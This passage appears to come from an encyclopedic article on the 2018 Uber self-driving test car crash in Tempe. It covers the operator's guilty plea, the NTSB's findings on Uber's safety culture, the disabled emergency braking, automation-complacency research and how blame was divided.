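### The guilty plea

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023. Garbarino accepted the agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Riess and Sottile reported in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* that she also had to pay restitution to "all victims", including insurance companies. Gizmodo noted that she avoided prison and that endangerment carries a far lighter sentence than negligent homicide.

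Prosecutor Tiffany Brady argued in court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her description left out Vasquez's work on the tablet, but watching the road was the most important part of the job.

Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber had failed to take steps that would have made the car safer and that, once it sent Vasquez out without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". "There's responsibility involving everybody here," he said, according to 12News, naming the state government, Uber, Herzberg and his own client.

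Garbarino imposed a much longer probation than Morrison had requested, and made it supervised. Press accounts of the hearing do not quote his reasons. Mitchell, the county's chief prosecutor, said afterwards that the sentence was appropriate given the "mitigating and aggravating factors", which she did not list. She added that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available". She was describing Vasquez's duty as that of a driver, a comparison Vasquez's lawyers had objected to in 2021.

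### What Vasquez admitted

The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records a conviction for endangerment under section 13-1201 of Arizona's criminal code. Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The original charge involved a different mental state and a different harm.

| | Negligent homicide | Endangerment |
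|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Criminal negligence: failing to perceive the risk | Recklessness: knowing of the risk and disregarding it |
| Harm | A death that the defendant caused | A substantial risk of imminent death or injury; no one need be hurt |
| Seriousness | Class 4 felony | Class 6 felony if the risk was of death, otherwise a misdemeanour |

Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to the less serious offence, although it requires a more culpable state of mind. She would have been guilty of endangerment even if Herzberg had stepped clear of the car. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that an attentive operator could have prevented the death, so the disputes over visibility and stopping distance lost most of their legal importance.

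The plea is also hard to reconcile with two arguments her lawyers had made, both of which she gave up by pleading guilty. In the motion, they said she had "every expectation" that checking her phone for messages was safe, and someone who believes that is not reckless. They had also said that typical inattention could never be a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave, which both recklessness and criminal negligence require.

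That does not mean she had come to believe they were wrong. Defendants often accept a lesser charge because a trial might end in prison, and this agreement guaranteed her probation. The endangerment conviction also does not establish what was on the phone, because she could have been reckless whether she was watching *The Voice* or reading Slack. NHPR's account of the hearing still gives both her lawyers' version and the authorities'.

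The plea settled only Vasquez's criminal liability, although Gizmodo wrote that it settled a long debate over who was to blame and that the answer was the human. Uber was not a defendant, and Garbarino did not have to decide how much the company had contributed to the crash.

Vasquez was convicted of an undesignated felony, meaning the court put off deciding whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Garbarino ruled that it would become a misdemeanour only "upon successful completion of her sentence". Three years of probation from the date of the hearing would have ended in July 2026. There appears to be no public report of whether she completed it or how the court designated the offence.

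## Whether the operator should carry the blame

### What the NTSB found

The plea left open how much of the blame for Herzberg's death Vasquez deserved. The most thorough attempt to determine the causes was the NTSB's final report, adopted in November 2019, almost four years before the plea. The agency named one probable cause, Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers dispute that her personal phone was what distracted her.

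The NTSB also found that Uber ATG contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment procedures, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all of these failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing.

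Uber ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in the field. Supervisors could have watched the cabin videos but rarely did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, judging her on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Arizona did little to make up for the company's lack of supervision, since it required a test car with an operator on board to meet only the conditions that applied to ordinary traffic.

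### Why both sides could use the report

The NTSB called Vasquez's longest look away from the road "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", a description that strongly favored the prosecution. But her lawyers could use two of the agency's other findings, that her distraction was typical of automation complacency and that Uber's safety culture had contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction".

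The NTSB's findings are compatible with the criminal court's. To help prevent another crash, the NTSB had reason to ask why Vasquez was distracted, and then why Uber failed to notice. In a criminal court, a good explanation for a defendant's conduct may justify a lighter sentence without making the defendant innocent.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency for Vasquez's phone use in a statement attached to the report. He also called Uber's managers complacent, who had taken the second person out of the cars when testing seemed to be going well. The comparison is fair, and in one respect it reflects worse on the managers, because they had time to think about a decision that affected every car in the fleet.

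### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking away, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated how the braking system would have responded. It used the car's recorded position and speed, tried 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, and assumed that the driver did nothing. In the simulation, the system detected her from 164 feet away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.1 seconds later. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

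These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful runs, she escaped because braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, so a small change in her pace could have changed the outcome. The NTSB reported that the system could prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was still doing almost 44 mph 1.5 seconds before impact. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its technology worked.

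However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general conclusion. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The evidence supports little more than the NTSB's conclusion that the Volvo system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

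By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had fixed the radar conflict that had led it to switch the system off. It moved its own radars to another frequency so that both systems could run together. It had also programmed its software to allow for jaywalkers, put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. Such a camera would almost certainly have alerted Vasquez when she looked away for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash. Uber made all these changes within nine months, which suggests that it could have put better safeguards in place earlier.

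### What experiments show about monitoring automation

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told a Senate committee that "drivers are poor at monitoring automation" (Sumwalt 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). Their monitoring tends to get worse as the technology improves, because people who rarely see a system fail stop expecting it to.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how 106 drivers supervising a highly reliable automated car on a test track responded to an obstacle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor clear instructions about the car's limits prevented these crashes. The paper concludes that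 the drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they needed to act.

This result weakens the claim that Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, because an operator who saw Herzberg might still have waited for the car to brake, especially after 73 trouble-free runs. But most drivers in the experiment avoided the obstacle, and they had less warning than Vasquez would have had. The vehicle ahead of them hid the obstacle until the last moment, while Herzberg was in plain view for more than five seconds.

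The experiment also tested people who were looking at the road, so it leaves out the most damaging part of the case against Vasquez, that she was looking away from it. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) came closer to her situation by filming 20 volunteers who drove partly automated cars for about a month. By the end, drivers using a Volvo system that controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

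Complacency can therefore affect people's choices as well as their concentration. But the study was small, and its volunteers were ordinary drivers who were not paid to watch the road or banned by an employer from using phones. It makes Vasquez's behaviour easier to understand but does not show that she could not help it. Uber's own records of phone violations also suggest that complacency affects operators' choices, and the company probably missed some violations because it seldom checked the videos. Given those records, Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would look at their phones.

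### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology but harms the operator.

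Part of this description fits Vasquez well. She had no say in how the software classified objects, when the alert sounded or how many people Uber put in the car. But she controlled where she looked, and she could take over at any time by steering or braking. One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to fly an aircraft with unreliable speed readings. Vasquez faced a much simpler problem. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

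The endangerment charge covered only Vasquez's own recklessness, which she admitted, so the court did not punish her for Uber's design or the company's other decisions. The term more accurately describes the overall outcome, because prosecutors charged nobody else and a criminal court therefore considered only her conduct.

### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

Awad et al. (2020) tested whether people are too ready to blame the human. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the version closest to the Tempe crash, the car drove itself while a human monitored it. The car stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian, and the human failed to intervene. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the car and the human were each to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

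*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed scores. In the first study, participants gave the human monitor an average blame score of 73 and the car 57. When a second machine did the monitoring instead, the car's score rose to 68. The car therefore received about 11 points less blame when the monitor was human, as Elish's theory would predict. This difference appeared only when both the car and the monitor had made a mistake. If only one was at fault, participants mainly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine.

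Awad and Levine concluded that juries would tend to be lenient toward manufacturers, but their later results make that prediction less convincing. In the first two studies, people scored the human about 17 points higher than the machine. In the last, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read about a crash in what looked like a newspaper article, and the gap was only 2.6 points. Other research is also mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites a study in which people blamed human and AI decision-makers about equally for bail decisions.

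The experiments also cannot show whether the public blamed Vasquez too much. In the invented crashes, the human and the machine made the same mistake, and nobody was looking at a phone. In Tempe, Vasquez had looked away from the road for a third of the drive, and Uber had spent months deciding how to test the car. Readers who blamed Vasquez more than Uber may have been biased towards blaming a human, or they may have thought her conduct was worse.

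### Which duties the law tested

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) sets out who was responsible for each failure that contributed to the crash. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: having duties in a job, causing harm, deserving moral blame and being legally liable. It separates them because someone can be responsible in one way but not another. The automated driving system helped to cause the crash, for example, but nobody can sensibly prosecute it. The table below summarises the legal outcomes the paper lists.

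| Failure | Who was responsible | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Vasquez | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of operators | Uber ATG | Not tested |
| Poor analysis of the risks of an experimental system | Uber ATG | Not tested |
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber ATG | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | Uber ATG | Not tested |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Herzberg | No liability |
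| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | No liability |

The pattern does not prove that Uber escaped liability it deserved. Ryan and colleagues knew of no specific legal duty that the company had broken in any of the four cases. The only standard they listed for any case was good engineering practice. The lack of clear rules may help explain why prosecutors found no case against Uber, although a charge such as negligent homicide does not require breaking a specific safety rule.

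A civil trial could have examined Uber's conduct under a lower standard of proof, but the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity. The public did lose a chance to have that conduct examined in court, but the family had no obligation to spend years on a test case.

No court decided what share of the fault was Vasquez's or tried Uber, and a prosecutor's decision not to charge a company is different from a judge or jury finding it innocent. Some academic accounts describe a much clearer outcome. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) incorrectly writes that the courts found Vasquez "fully" at fault and that Uber was "completely exonerated". Chiodo also quotes a claim that civil liability fell on Vasquez, but the restitution she had to pay was part of her criminal sentence.

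*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) makes the opposite mistake, saying the NTSB found Uber's safety culture to be the most likely cause of the crash, when the agency listed it as a contributing factor. The paper also says Vasquez is still awaiting trial, although one of its footnotes cites a news report of her guilty plea.

### The case against the operator

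Uber employed operators because it expected its software to make mistakes. The software's failure to recognise Herzberg was the kind of mistake Vasquez was there to deal with, so it does little to excuse her. Her training had covered the system's limitations and prepared her for jaywalkers, and according to Landsberg, she knew that Uber banned phone use.

Herzberg had no part in any arrangement between Vasquez and Uber. Whatever Uber had failed to do, a pedestrian on Mill Avenue depended on the person in the driver's seat to watch the road. This argument is somewhat weaker if Vasquez was reading work messages that Uber expected her to follow, as her lawyers say. But even then, she looked away far more often and for far longer than was safe.

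### The case against the company

A company that relies on human attention has to plan for lapses. Uber ATG had 254 operators in Tempe. Even if each was careful nearly all the time, one of them would almost certainly be looking away at some point when the software made a mistake. Uber nevertheless removed the second operator from each car, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and delayed its own system's response to an emergency. Each decision made the remaining operator's attention more important, yet the company hardly ever checked whether operators were paying attention.

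Chiodo argues that Uber expected its operators to be superhuman, partly because they had to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake for long periods. That is a fair criticism of the job's design. Chiodo also suggests that letting operators take a phone that could play videos into the car was itself a safety failure. Uber could easily have made them leave their personal phones behind, and a rule that managers rarely enforced was a poor substitute.

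Uber's best reply is that employers are entitled to expect trained adults to follow a simple, important rule. The argument is less persuasive because Uber had already caught so many of its operators breaking that rule.

### Two culpable parties and one prosecution

Vasquez and Uber can both be to blame. Uber should have planned for an operator looking away, but that does not make Vasquez less responsible for doing so. The evidence fits this view better than one that blames only Vasquez or only Uber. On this view, the problem with the prosecution is that it was incomplete, and dropping the charge against Vasquez would not have fixed that.

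The operator was easier to prosecute because prosecutors had a video of her looking away from the road, while Uber's failings were the work of many people, most of whom were never publicly named. Ryan and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". It is a poor reason to be satisfied with the result, since it means that a company can reduce its managers' legal risk by spreading decisions among them.

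Chiodo asks whether the outcome will deter others. Vasquez's conviction gives operators a strong reason to put their phones away, but it gives companies much less reason to hire a second operator or check their videos. Criminal charges are evidently not the only source of pressure, since Uber improved its safeguards without being prosecuted, but it did so only after Herzberg's death.

### Other ways to divide responsibility

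Later cases show that the law can divide responsibility differently. Los Angeles prosecutors again charged only the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. In the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami could consider both the driver and the manufacturer. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, killed a woman in Florida. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the blame to him and 33 percent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by giving the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. But the government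 can authorise a car only if it can drive safely without anyone monitoring it. Uber's car could not, and Vasquez's job was to monitor it, so the immunity would not have covered her.
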